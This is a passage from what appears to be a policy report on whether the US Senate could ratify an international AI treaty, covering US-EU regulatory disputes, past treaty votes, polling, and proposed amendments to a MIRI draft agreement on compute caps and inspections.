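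The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Ohio Republican Jim Jordan, focused on speech. Its staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (July 2025), drew on documents subpoenaed from nine technology companies and argued that the DSA compels censorship worldwide. A sequel followed in February 2026, and the committee's summary of it, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), alleges that the Commission used more than 100 private meetings to press platforms to change their global rules. A Commission spokesman called the allegations "pure nonsense" (quoted in Thunder, *Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU*).

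In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to more than a dozen American companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, according to the FTC. His letter warned that a company that weakened encryption or censored Americans to satisfy a foreign government might be deceiving its customers. American law forbids such deception, so a company could break it by obeying a foreign law.

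On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. Within two weeks the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among others, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. On December 23 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States for what it considered censorship of Americans. They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

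In April 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the US and the EU were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever", as quoted in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. But in June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. On July 23 the EU fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices, and predicted that the EU would cancel the fines. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) quotes his complaint that America was "not a 'PIGGYBANK' for Europe".

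In September the Justice Department asked to join X's appeal against its fine at the EU's General Court. The Commission replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to legislate to protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Sovereigntists could hardly dispute this principle, because they claim the same right for Congress.

The campaign may change after the November midterms. House Republicans will have fewer seats, but they chose Jordan as their leader. Jahangir and Jackson (2026) ask in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?* whether he will continue the campaign in that role.

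The AI Act has been a smaller part of this quarrel. American diplomats lobbied against its code of practice in the spring of 2025, but Trump's memorandum does not name the act, and the biggest threats followed fines under other laws. This record may be a poor guide to how Washington would react to enforcement of the act, because the Commission could not fine a large-model developer under it until August 2026.

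### Are the complaints right?

Washington's broadest complaint is that European rules reach beyond Europe. This is generally a weak legal argument, because a country may regulate what companies sell in its territory, wherever they are based. A developer that keeps its model out of Europe generally has no duties under the AI Act. The United States also applies its own laws abroad. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, points to the CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can make a provider hand over data it controls even if the data is stored in another country.

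The Justice Department has a better argument about who has to pay. The Commission held Elon Musk personally liable for X's fine, along with his companies, and treated businesses under his control as a single economic unit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), some of those businesses had no connection to the service at issue. The department has raised a real legal question in a European court by invoking the "corporate veil", the principle that a company's owners are not usually responsible for its debts or penalties.

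European law can also affect Americans without applying to them. A company that trains one model for the whole world may give American users a version built to comply with EU law, because maintaining two would cost more. Ferguson worried about this, and the concern is the more plausible part of the House reports. The DSA does not generally require platforms to remove content worldwide. But in 2019 the EU's highest court held that EU law did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove insults to a politician worldwide.

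The speech complaint fits some European actions much better than others. The fine against X was for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate advertising archive and restricting researchers' access to public data. None of these findings required X to delete a post. A better example for Americans is in Britain, where the regulator fined 4chan, an American message board with no British office, £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to provide information under the Online Safety Act.

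The R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) describes a House bill that would stop American courts from enforcing foreign censorship judgments and fines. American courts have long declined to collect other governments' penalties, so the bill may change less than its supporters hope. It would also do little for a company with assets in Europe, because European authorities can collect from those assets.

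Trump is right that Europeans benefit from the fines, which go into the EU budget and reduce what member countries must contribute. This gives regulators an interest in large penalties, which makes the accusation easier to believe, but it does not make the fines improper. Google was fined for favoring its own services in search results and restricting app developers who wanted to offer customers cheaper deals elsewhere, and it can appeal to a court.

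In his memorandum, Trump also complains that foreign rules expose sensitive information to "potentially hostile foreign regulators". The Apple order justified that fear, because criminals or Chinese spies could also exploit a weakness built for British police. The AI Act's access provisions are narrower, and officials must keep what they learn confidential.

The complaint about unequal treatment is partly true. Five of the seven companies that the Commission had placed under the DMA by 2024 were American. But Trump's further claim that such rules "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies", quoted by ITIF (2026), is false. The seven included ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025.

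The AI Act's training compute threshold does not mention nationality, but it can burden American companies more than Chinese ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with less than a third of the threshold amount, so the Act did not presume that the model posed systemic risk. American developers, which had more chips, exceeded the threshold earlier. An agreement with a lower threshold would treat American and Chinese developers more evenly, but it would also regulate many more companies.

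### What the companies accepted

While the US government was opposing EU regulation, most of the leading American developers agreed to follow the EU's AI code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the act and show the AI Office by other means that it complies.

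Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the code, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

The safety chapter requires signatories to disclose much of what an inspector would want to know. A signatory writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each covered model, and normally arranges for outside experts to test the model. It must also report serious incidents, the gravest within two days and some others within fifteen. xAI accepted all this, even though its owner is fighting the EU in court and xAI itself is suing California over a law on disclosing training data. For xAI, at least, copyright and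 data disclosure were harder to accept than safety reports.

Google signed but warned that some requirements might expose trade secrets. The signatures show that most leading American developers considered this much reporting to a foreign regulator tolerable, but not that they liked the underlying law, which they had little choice about if they wanted European customers. The companies had not agreed to let the regulator approve each training run, to host permanent inspectors, or to share anything with China.

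### What consent would change

An AI treaty would differ from these rules because the United States would have agreed to it, which would greatly weaken the complaint about reach. If the Senate approved a compute cap and Congress enacted it, a company in Texas would be obeying American law. But the complaint would return if an international body could fine American companies or rewrite the rules.

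| Complaint | Example from Europe or Britain | Would American consent remove it? | What could revive it in a treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach beyond borders | Britain's fine on 4chan | Mostly, for rules the Senate has read | New rules made by an international body |
| Fines | €890 million from Google | Only if the United States keeps the money | Penalties paid to other countries or an international body |
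| Speech rules | Pressure on platforms to change global rules | No | A ban on publishing AI research |
| Access to secrets | The order to Apple | No | Copies of models or training data going to China |
| Unequal burden | Five of seven companies under the DMA | Partly, if China accepts the same limits | A cap that stops the country in the lead |

The free speech objection would remain, because a treaty cannot override the First Amendment and many Americans would dislike foreign influence over what they may say or read even if a court allowed it.

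American consent to an agreement would do least to answer objections about sharing secrets. The administration objected when Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, wanted encrypted data, and under the MIRI draft secret information would go to China. A senator could accept that the United States had freely agreed to this and still think it a terrible idea.

Ferguson's letter also points to a practical problem. If a developer promised users that their conversations would stay private, and the agreement then required it to show those conversations to inspectors, a later administration might accuse the company of deceiving its customers. Congress would have to protect companies that complied and tell users in advance what inspectors could see.

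Equal limits would address Trump's complaint that Europe spares Chinese firms, provided that someone could check China's compliance. They would not address Vance's complaint in Paris that safety rules hold back innovation, an objection that applies to American laws too.

A treaty would be harder to accept than European law for two reasons. First, a company that dislikes the AI Act can keep its model out of Europe, as Apple withdrew a feature from Britain, but it could not escape a cap that applied in the United States. Second, the American government can now threaten tariffs when it dislikes a European decision, but under a treaty it would have promised to cooperate, and retaliating might violate the treaty.

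The administration does accept agreed limits on digital regulation when they bind other countries. Its recent trade deal with South Korea includes a commitment that American companies will not face discrimination in digital services policy, ITIF notes. South Korea made that promise under the threat of tariffs, so it is a poor example of free consent. But it shows that Washington's objection is not to international commitments as such. An AI agreement could include a similar protection and settle who collects the fines:

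> Each Party will enforce this Agreement against companies in its own territory and keep any fines it collects. For a serious violation, the maximum fine must be at least 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. No Party may apply the rules of this Agreement more strictly to a company because of its nationality. No international body may fine a company.

This clause would remove the reason to accuse a foreign regulator of theft, since no other country would profit from punishing an American company. It would not stop the EU from enforcing its own AI Act on models sold in Europe, so companies might still face two sets of rules. If negotiators also tried to shield American companies from the act, the EU would assert its own sovereign right to enforce it.

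The drawback is weaker enforcement. The clause sets the maximum fine that national law must allow, but each government would decide how much to impose. An administration friendly to a developer could fine it $10,000 for a prohibited run, and China could be just as lenient with its own companies. The other side could complain about the government but could not punish the company.

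## Whether concessions in design win votes

Most of the changes suggested so far, such as the warrant procedure and the 72-hour rule for temporary limits, would make an agreement more acceptable to Americans but slower or easier to evade. They are worthwhile only if they would change some senators' votes. Between 1999 and 2012, the Senate voted on three disputed treaties after their supporters had made concessions to critics, and it approved one.

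### Three treaties and their concessions

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would prohibit all nuclear explosions. President Clinton promised critics that he would fund a program to maintain American weapons without testing and would keep the ability to resume tests. He also said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify an essential weapon as safe and reliable. Democrats offered to write these promises into the Senate's resolution of approval.

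The concessions changed few votes. On October 13, 1999, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got 48 votes to 51, 19 short of what it needed, and only four Republicans supported it. Critics still doubted that the program to maintain warheads without testing would work for decades, and that very small tests could be detected. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, voted no partly because he thought the treaty could not be verified. His vote is good evidence that some objections were sincere. But Republican leaders had allowed less than two weeks between setting the date and voting, and 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, had signed a letter asking for a delay. A slower process might have won more Republican votes.

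New START, which President Obama signed with Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Republicans wanted more money for the American nuclear weapons complex and a guarantee that the treaty would not restrict missile defense. Obama raised planned spending on the complex to about $85 billion over ten years and promised in writing to go ahead with missile defenses in Europe. The Senate added conditions on both subjects but did not change the treaty's text, because that would have reopened negotiations with Moscow.

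The Senate approved New START on December 22, 2010, by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee announced his support after Obama confirmed in a letter his plans to fund nuclear weapons modernization. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had led the Republican demands for that money, got most of it but voted no. Critics continued to object that the treaty ignored Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. Some also wanted more inspections, because the treaty dropped the permanent American monitoring at Russia's Votkinsk missile plant.

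The disability convention is the strongest evidence against the idea that redrafting wins votes. It commits members to equal rights for disabled people and drew on a 1990 American law. The Senate resolution declared that the convention was not self-executing, that American law already met its requirements, and that the UN committee overseeing it could not compel the United States to do anything. On December 4, 2012, senators voted 61 to 38 for the resolution, five votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Eight Republicans voted for it, but Jerry Moran of Kansas, who had announced his support in May, voted against it.

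Home-schooling groups had told parents that the UN might interfere in how they raised disabled children. The conditions had already dealt with most of this objection, because they would have kept American courts from enforcing the convention. One legal worry remained, because declaring a treaty non-self-executing does not limit the power that *Missouri v. Holland* gives Congress. A more telling objection concerned the timing of the vote rather than the text. In September, 36 Republican senators, enough to defeat any treaty, had signed a letter opposing votes on treaties between the election and the new Congress. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention again in 2014, when that objection no longer applied, but the full Senate never voted on it again.

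In all three cases, the concessions came in budgets, letters and Senate conditions, and the treaty stayed the same. The Law of the Sea Convention is the only case in this group where other countries rewrote the rules to meet American objections, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

### Four explanations for the votes

If senators object mainly to an agreement's design, a concession should win over those who asked for it. It apparently did with Alexander, and with Lott on chemical weapons in 1997. But the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, in Alexander's state, stood to gain from the new spending, so local interests could explain his vote equally well.

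The parties of the senators and the president explain more of the pattern. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which George W. Bush signed with Russia, also limited nuclear warheads but contained no inspections of its own, and the Senate approved it 95-0. New START had detailed inspections, yet 26 senators voted against it, all of them Republicans. The clearest difference was that a Democratic president had signed it. The comparison is imperfect because, when the Senate approved Bush's treaty, inspections under an older treaty were still running and relations with Russia were better.

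Industry support seems to be helpful but not sufficient. Chemical manufacturers backed the Chemical Weapons Convention because they would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out, and it passed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the Law of the Sea Convention, but it stalled.

Some senators may judge a treaty only by whether it makes the country safer. New START restored American inspections in Russia, which had lapsed a year earlier, while the disability convention offered no military benefit. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported both New START, which the Senate approved, and the test ban, which it rejected, so senators did not just follow military advice.

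Six treaties are too few to separate these explanations. New START had a large Democratic majority, military support, new funding and a security benefit all at once. Presidents also concede the most on treaties that are already in trouble, so a treaty with many conditions can do badly even if every condition gained votes.

For AI, the explanations make different predictions.

| If votes depend mainly on | Prediction for an AI treaty | Evidence that would count against it |
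| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | A compute cap without foreign inspectors wins more Republicans than the same cap with them | Critics of inspectors oppose both versions |
| Party and president | Republicans accept from Trump what they would reject from a Democrat | Many Republicans oppose a treaty that Trump sends |
| Industry | Votes follow the AI developers and chip makers | Senators reject a treaty that most of these companies support |
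| Security benefit | Support rises after a serious AI incident, or once inspectors can reliably catch cheating | Neither event changes many votes |

Two of these explanations, industry support and presidential support, currently predict different outcomes. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown, while Trump has resisted one because of China. If Republican senators continue to side with Trump, industry support will seem to matter less than the president's.

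Party lines on AI may also be less fixed than they were on nuclear weapons. In ExpertFile's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, political scientists took the Senate's 99-1 vote against barring state AI laws as a sign that the two parties' leaders agreed on regulation. But a vote to let Texas and California write their own rules is weak evidence of how senators would treat rules agreed with China.

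### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans like the idea of an AI treaty. In February 2026, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults whether the United States should work with other nations to "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 77% were in favor, including 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. The program then surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, and Republican support ranged from 63% to 85% across these places. A person could agree with that proposal and still oppose allowing Chinese inspectors into the United States.

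An earlier survey by the Program for Public Consultation came closer to testing a sovereignty objection. In the summer of 2025, it asked 1,202 adults about a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire without human control, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Respondents first read arguments on both sides. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that limits on the United States could give its enemies an advantage. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74% still supported the proposal, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Overall support had been 81% a year earlier.

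Republican voters also like the idea of a deal with China if Trump makes it on American terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted in May among 750 Republican voters, found 77% in favor of such a negotiation and 9% against. But the question described Trump making China accept "American rules", with America setting the global standard. No Chinese government would sign that agreement, and the result is little guide to support for an agreement that bound both countries equally.

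Poll answers about falling behind China depend on the wording of the question. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. A treaty that also slowed China would offer these voters a different choice.

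Support for stopping AI development falls when pollsters offer a milder option. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options in September 2026. 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. When the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. Going by these polls, an agreement like the one Trager and colleagues propose would win public support more easily than the MIRI draft.

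#### Experiments that vary the terms

A conjoint experiment can show which clauses of a treaty gain or lose support, which an ordinary poll cannot. People choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices.

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested proposals for regulating AI on respondents in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether regulation was national or international. Americans preferred safety and government rules but showed no clear preference between national and international regulation, whereas respondents in Britain, Germany and three other countries preferred international rules. The word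 "international" alone apparently neither attracts nor puts off the average American.

In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv tested features closer to those of a treaty. In 2024 they surveyed 45,135 adults in six countries, including the United States and China, varying how many countries took part, who wrote the proposal, and whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent. In their preliminary results, people preferred broad participation, proposals led by the UN, and at least some kinds of enforcement. Sovereigntists would expect Americans to dislike UN leadership and enforcement, but the enforcement result combines all six countries, so it is weak evidence of American opinion.

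Neither experiment varied inspections or vetoes, and a proposal written by China is different from a treaty that China joins. A more useful experiment would show Republican voters the same compute cap with American, Chinese or third-country inspectors, and tell half of them that Trump supports it. If his endorsement changed their support far more than the inspectors' nationality did, negotiators should focus on persuading the White House.

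Public support for a treaty is a weak guide to how the Senate will vote. In 1999, polls found that about four in five Americans supported the nuclear test ban treaty, but it fell far short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. Most supporters of a treaty never contact a senator, while a small group that feels threatened may call every day, as home-schooling parents did over the disability rights treaty in 2012. Senators from just 17 states can also block a treaty that the rest of the country wants.

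### Finding 67 votes

Republicans held the outgoing Senate by 53 seats to 47, counting two independents with the Democrats (Skinner, Gooding and Frank, *Senate election results*, 2026). If all 100 senators voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, so even with every Democrat in favor it would need 20 Republicans. Democrats gained nine seats in the November elections, which gives them a 56-44 majority from January 2027 (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). A treaty with all 56 Democrats in favor would then need 11 Republicans, a quarter of the Republican members.

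The table applies the Republican support for four earlier treaties to the new Senate, assuming that every Democrat votes yes.

| Treaty | Republicans in favor | Same share of 44 Republicans | Total votes in the new Senate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 | 23 | 79 |
| Test ban, 1999 | 4 of 54 | 3 | 59 |
| New START, 2010 | 13 of 42 | 14 | 70 |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 8 of 47 | 7 | 63 |

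An AI treaty with New START's level of Republican support would pass with three votes to spare, so concessions that moved only four senators could decide the result. If Republican support were at the test ban's level, the same concessions would not change the result.

The Republican Party has changed since those votes. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, only Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski were still senators in 2026. Democrats might not be united either, even though Ossoff wants a treaty. If five Democrats opposed an agreement because they thought it was too weak or relied too much on trusting China, it would need 16 Republicans.

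The new Senate can vote on an AI treaty only if Trump sends it one, because it sits until January 3, 2029, and his term ends on January 20. Democratic presidents sent or resubmitted all four treaties in the table, so it doesn't show how Republicans would vote on a treaty from Trump, which they might support in much larger numbers. But Trump would first have to want a treaty, and he has opposed anything that might "stifle" AI.

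## One draft agreement rewritten to meet the objections

Suppose a president sent the Senate the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues had already made several concessions to sovereignty in it. The United States could veto any decision of the Executive Council or the technical body. It would have to approve the members of each challenge inspection team, and it could face no more than 20 of these inspections a year. Inspectors at training sites could not remove data or storage devices. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by contrast, would let a bare majority of a 15-member council order a challenge inspection in the United States.

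The lawyer could go further in two ways. A light rewrite would keep foreign inspectors but require them to follow American procedures. A heavy rewrite would keep them out, leave verification to each government's own agencies and intelligence services, and give no international body the power to bind the United States. Most of the changes would affect what China may do, so they would need Beijing's agreement, and the Senate could not make them through ratification conditions alone.

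### Articles that need short changes

For the light version, six articles need only a sentence or two of new wording.

| Article and provision | Objection | Amended wording | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| III: the technical body's head can change limits for 30 days | An unelected official sets American rules | "A change binds a Party only when that Party applies it under its own law." | Up to 72 hours' delay, and either country can decline |
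| V: all clusters above 16 H100s registered in 120 days; chip moves need approval | Burden on small owners; foreign control of moves within the country | "Clusters of up to 100 H100-equivalents may register within two years. Domestic moves require only notice." | Small clusters stay unregistered for longer |
| VI: sales of chipmaking equipment need both powers' consent | Beijing could block an American factory | "Domestic sales require only notice." | A country could build factories and then leave |
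| VII: devices may let the Council switch chips off | Foreign access to an off switch | "Only the host Party may switch off chips in its territory." | A cheating government would leave them on |
| XI: the Council can order a country to give up hardware | Punishment by an international body | "No finding has effect in a Party's courts without an act of its legislature." | Little, since each power can already block findings against itself |
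| XIV: amendments take effect when the Council agrees | A president could bypass the Senate | "An amendment binds a Party after approval under its constitution." | Months or years of delay |

The change to Article V gives up less than it seems to. The article sets a deadline of 120 days, but by an estimate in an appendix to the draft, authorities would need about two years to find the smallest clusters. A cluster of 100 H100s would take 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so under either wording, an owner who stayed hidden could finish six banned runs in those two years.

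The change to Article VI is riskier. Scher and colleagues restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. The Council could still limit how many chips the world makes each year, but only if both governments agreed.

The light version would keep the draft's inspectors, cameras and power measurements at declared data centers, with managed access for military work. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today but too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring, so inspectors could not replace the cameras. The light version would not let the military close whole halls to inspectors, because even a small share of hidden chips could soon exceed the draft's low cap.

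### Chinese approval and copies of models

Article IV requires written approval from a Chinese inspector before an American company can start a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The light version would use the 14-day notice rule described earlier, so that the run could start under an American license unless both governments objected. Inspectors would check the code against a list of banned techniques instead of approved ones. The article also lets the technical body pause a run and ask for copies of the model, which the lawyer could replace with this:

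> Inspectors may ask the host Party to pause a training run. The host Party will decide within 24 hours and give its reasons. The developer keeps every copy of the model. The technical body may test a copy on the developer's computers and take away only the results.

A data center with 10,000 H100s could almost finish the largest permitted run during the 24 hours the government has to make its decision. Pausing the run automatically for that time would solve the problem, but it would also let a Chinese inspector interrupt American companies at will. Without the automatic pause, the United States would lose the same power over Chinese runs.

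The rule on copies would also settle a contradiction in the draft. Under Article XIII, a government gets no access to models it did not train unless the owner agrees. But Article X requires the technical body to give both governments everything it receives, unfiltered. The light version would limit Article X to findings about compliance, chip counts and test results. Each government would then have to trust the technical body's staff more, because it could not examine the underlying code and data itself.

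### The research ban and embedded auditors

Articles VIII and IX would ban some research, including teaching and publishing it, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organizations. The First Amendment objection is strong, so the light version would drop the ban on speech and keep foreign auditors out of laboratories:

> No Party will permit a training run above 10^22 FLOP that uses a prohibited technique, or fund research on such techniques. Each Party will appoint its own auditors to check compliance at organizations that conduct large training runs. This Agreement does not restrict publication, teaching or discussion.

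*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that such auditors could use an AI system to read an organization's code and report only possible violations, so no outsider would see the rest. Inspectors would still need to make sure that the organization had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system.

It is unclear how much this change would weaken verification, because the original ban would also be hard to verify. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of those innovations with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips, an amount he considers effectively undetectable. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the larger experiments that researchers often need to find out whether an idea works at scale.

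The bigger loss would be deterrence. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cap would take at least ten years to lose as much strictness as it now loses in one. He calls his estimate speculative, and AI systems that can do research would make progress depend less on the number of willing scientists.

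### Challenge inspections

Article X requires access to a suspected site within 24 hours. The light version would add the warrant procedure proposed earlier, which allows up to 120 hours. It would also add American escorts and a minimum number of inspectors that each country must accept.

To compensate for the delay, each country could call for five inspections a year that would go ahead unless the United States and China both voted to stop them. The draft's overall limit of 20 would remain. Some senators would object to giving up the American veto, but China would lose its veto too.

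### Force

Article XII would let a member attack another country's AI hardware as a last resort. The attacker would decide for itself whether it had credible evidence. It would have to explain the attack publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to respond to a proportionate attack with reprisals or even sanctions. The Council would review the attack afterward, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

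Under the draft, the United States would promise not to retaliate if China bombed a data center in Virginia and met these conditions. No treaty can take away Congress's power to declare war, but using that power might violate this treaty. The article does not oblige Americans to fight, which Lodge feared the League Covenant would do. It could, however, give a president an argument for bombing another country without asking Congress. The draft bases the right to attack on self-defense under the UN Charter, but the Charter provides for self-defense against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack.

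Both amended versions would replace the article:

> Nothing in this Agreement authorizes the use of force or limits a Party's right to defend itself. If a Party refuses an inspection that this Agreement requires, or exceeds a training limit, any other Party may stop selling it AI chips after 30 days.

Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They spelled it out to strengthen deterrence and prevent abuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. If governments would do that anyway, deleting Article XII would leave much of the deterrent in place but remove the rules meant to restrain an attack.

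MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) trusts deterrence less, arguing that some powerful actors want superintelligence too much for threats to stop them, so governments must make it impossible to build. Under the amended article, the United States would also lose China's promise not to retaliate for an American strike on a secret data center in a third country. For countries outside the agreement, MIRI also relies on controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access, which the amended article would not affect.

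### Leaving the agreement

Article XV lets a country withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to destroy all its AI chip clusters above the 16-H100 threshold and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or send them abroad to a place the Council approved. It would also remain exposed to attack under Article XII.

For a sovereigntist, this may be the worst provision in the draft. The United States could legally take back its freedom to train large models only after giving up the hardware to do it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no ready precedent for such terms. The amended article would read:

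> A Party may withdraw on 12 months' notice. All limits and inspections continue during that period. The withdrawing Party keeps its AI hardware, and the other Parties may end their own obligations on the same day.

This would make the right to leave real, but it would also remove the draft's main protection against a country that prepares for a race while still a member. The other members would have a year to prepare and could resume training on the same day.

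### A version without foreign inspectors

The heavy version would be short enough to print on a page:

> 1. Each Party will prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and enforce the limit through its own agencies and courts.
> 2. Every 90 days, each Party will report the location and size of its AI chip clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. It will give 14 days' notice of training runs above 10^22 FLOP.
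> 3. Each Party will check compliance by its own means. No Party will interfere with another's satellites or hide AI hardware from them.
> 4. No body may make decisions that bind a Party. Any change to this agreement requires each Party's approval under its own constitution.

It would also include the amended articles on force and withdrawal. Two remote checks, locating chips by their response times and inspecting data centers by video, could supplement the reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the first as not invasive and the second as relatively invasive only during setup. The paper proposes both for enforcing export controls but suggests that they could later help monitor an AI agreement.

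They would not find a site that a government had left out of its reports. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments can still find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by satellite, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

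Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government hiding its chips could keep secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips may have no traceable owner. In a year, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, 300 times the cap.

| | MIRI draft | Light version | Heavy version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
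| Objections left | Foreign approval of training, the research ban, attacks on American soil, loss of chips on leaving, loss of the American lead | Chinese inspectors in data centers, loss of the veto over inspections, loss of the lead | Loss of the lead, and a stronger fear that China will cheat |
| Violations still detectable | Banned runs at declared sites; many hidden clusters above about 100 H100s; some banned research | Most banned runs at declared sites; hidden clusters if evidence survives the delay; little research | Large sites that nobody has hidden well; obvious errors in reports |
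| What China would gain from the same terms | A veto over American runs, access to American code and data, and a claimed right to attack American data centers | Training without American approval, up to 120 hours before an inspection, and the right to leave with its chips | No American inspectors, room to hide clusters, and the right to leave with its chips |

### The likely reply from MIRI

Scher and colleagues would probably answer that weaker terms would fail to prevent superintelligence. They argue that a breakout anywhere "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so catching most violations is not enough. In their view, inspectors cannot reliably tell what today's chips are doing without physical access. They also expect each power to assume that the other is hiding chips, which could undermine an agreement based on voluntary declarations.

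This reply is convincing against the heavy version with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a government could exceed the cap hundreds of times at a site nobody had found. It is weaker against a much higher cap. Of the four proposals with strict caps that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the MIRI draft has the lowest cap, and two others use 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that. But Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how much training is safe, and better algorithms would make a higher cap riskier every year.

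The reply is weaker against the light version, which keeps the chip register, the inspectors and the low cap. The light version's weakest points are its research rules and the right to leave with the chips. Deleting the article on force, or keeping models on their developers' computers, would probably weaken the agreement much less.

MIRI might even accept the heavy version as a first step. Its *Summary* (2026) sketches a path in which the United States and China exchange information about their AI systems and give notice of major training runs before negotiating verifiable limits. The heavy version would add a cap to that exchange before anyone could fully verify compliance with it.

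The original draft may also be too weak. Scher and colleagues based it on the AI of August 2025, when they thought that running existing models would do little to advance superintelligence. They wrote that once AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would have to control how people use finished models as well as how developers train them. By June 2026, Scher had come to expect that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when an agreement took effect. Inspectors would then need to know what millions of running models were working on, which would mean monitoring some of the private conversations and company work that Americans most want to keep from foreign officials.
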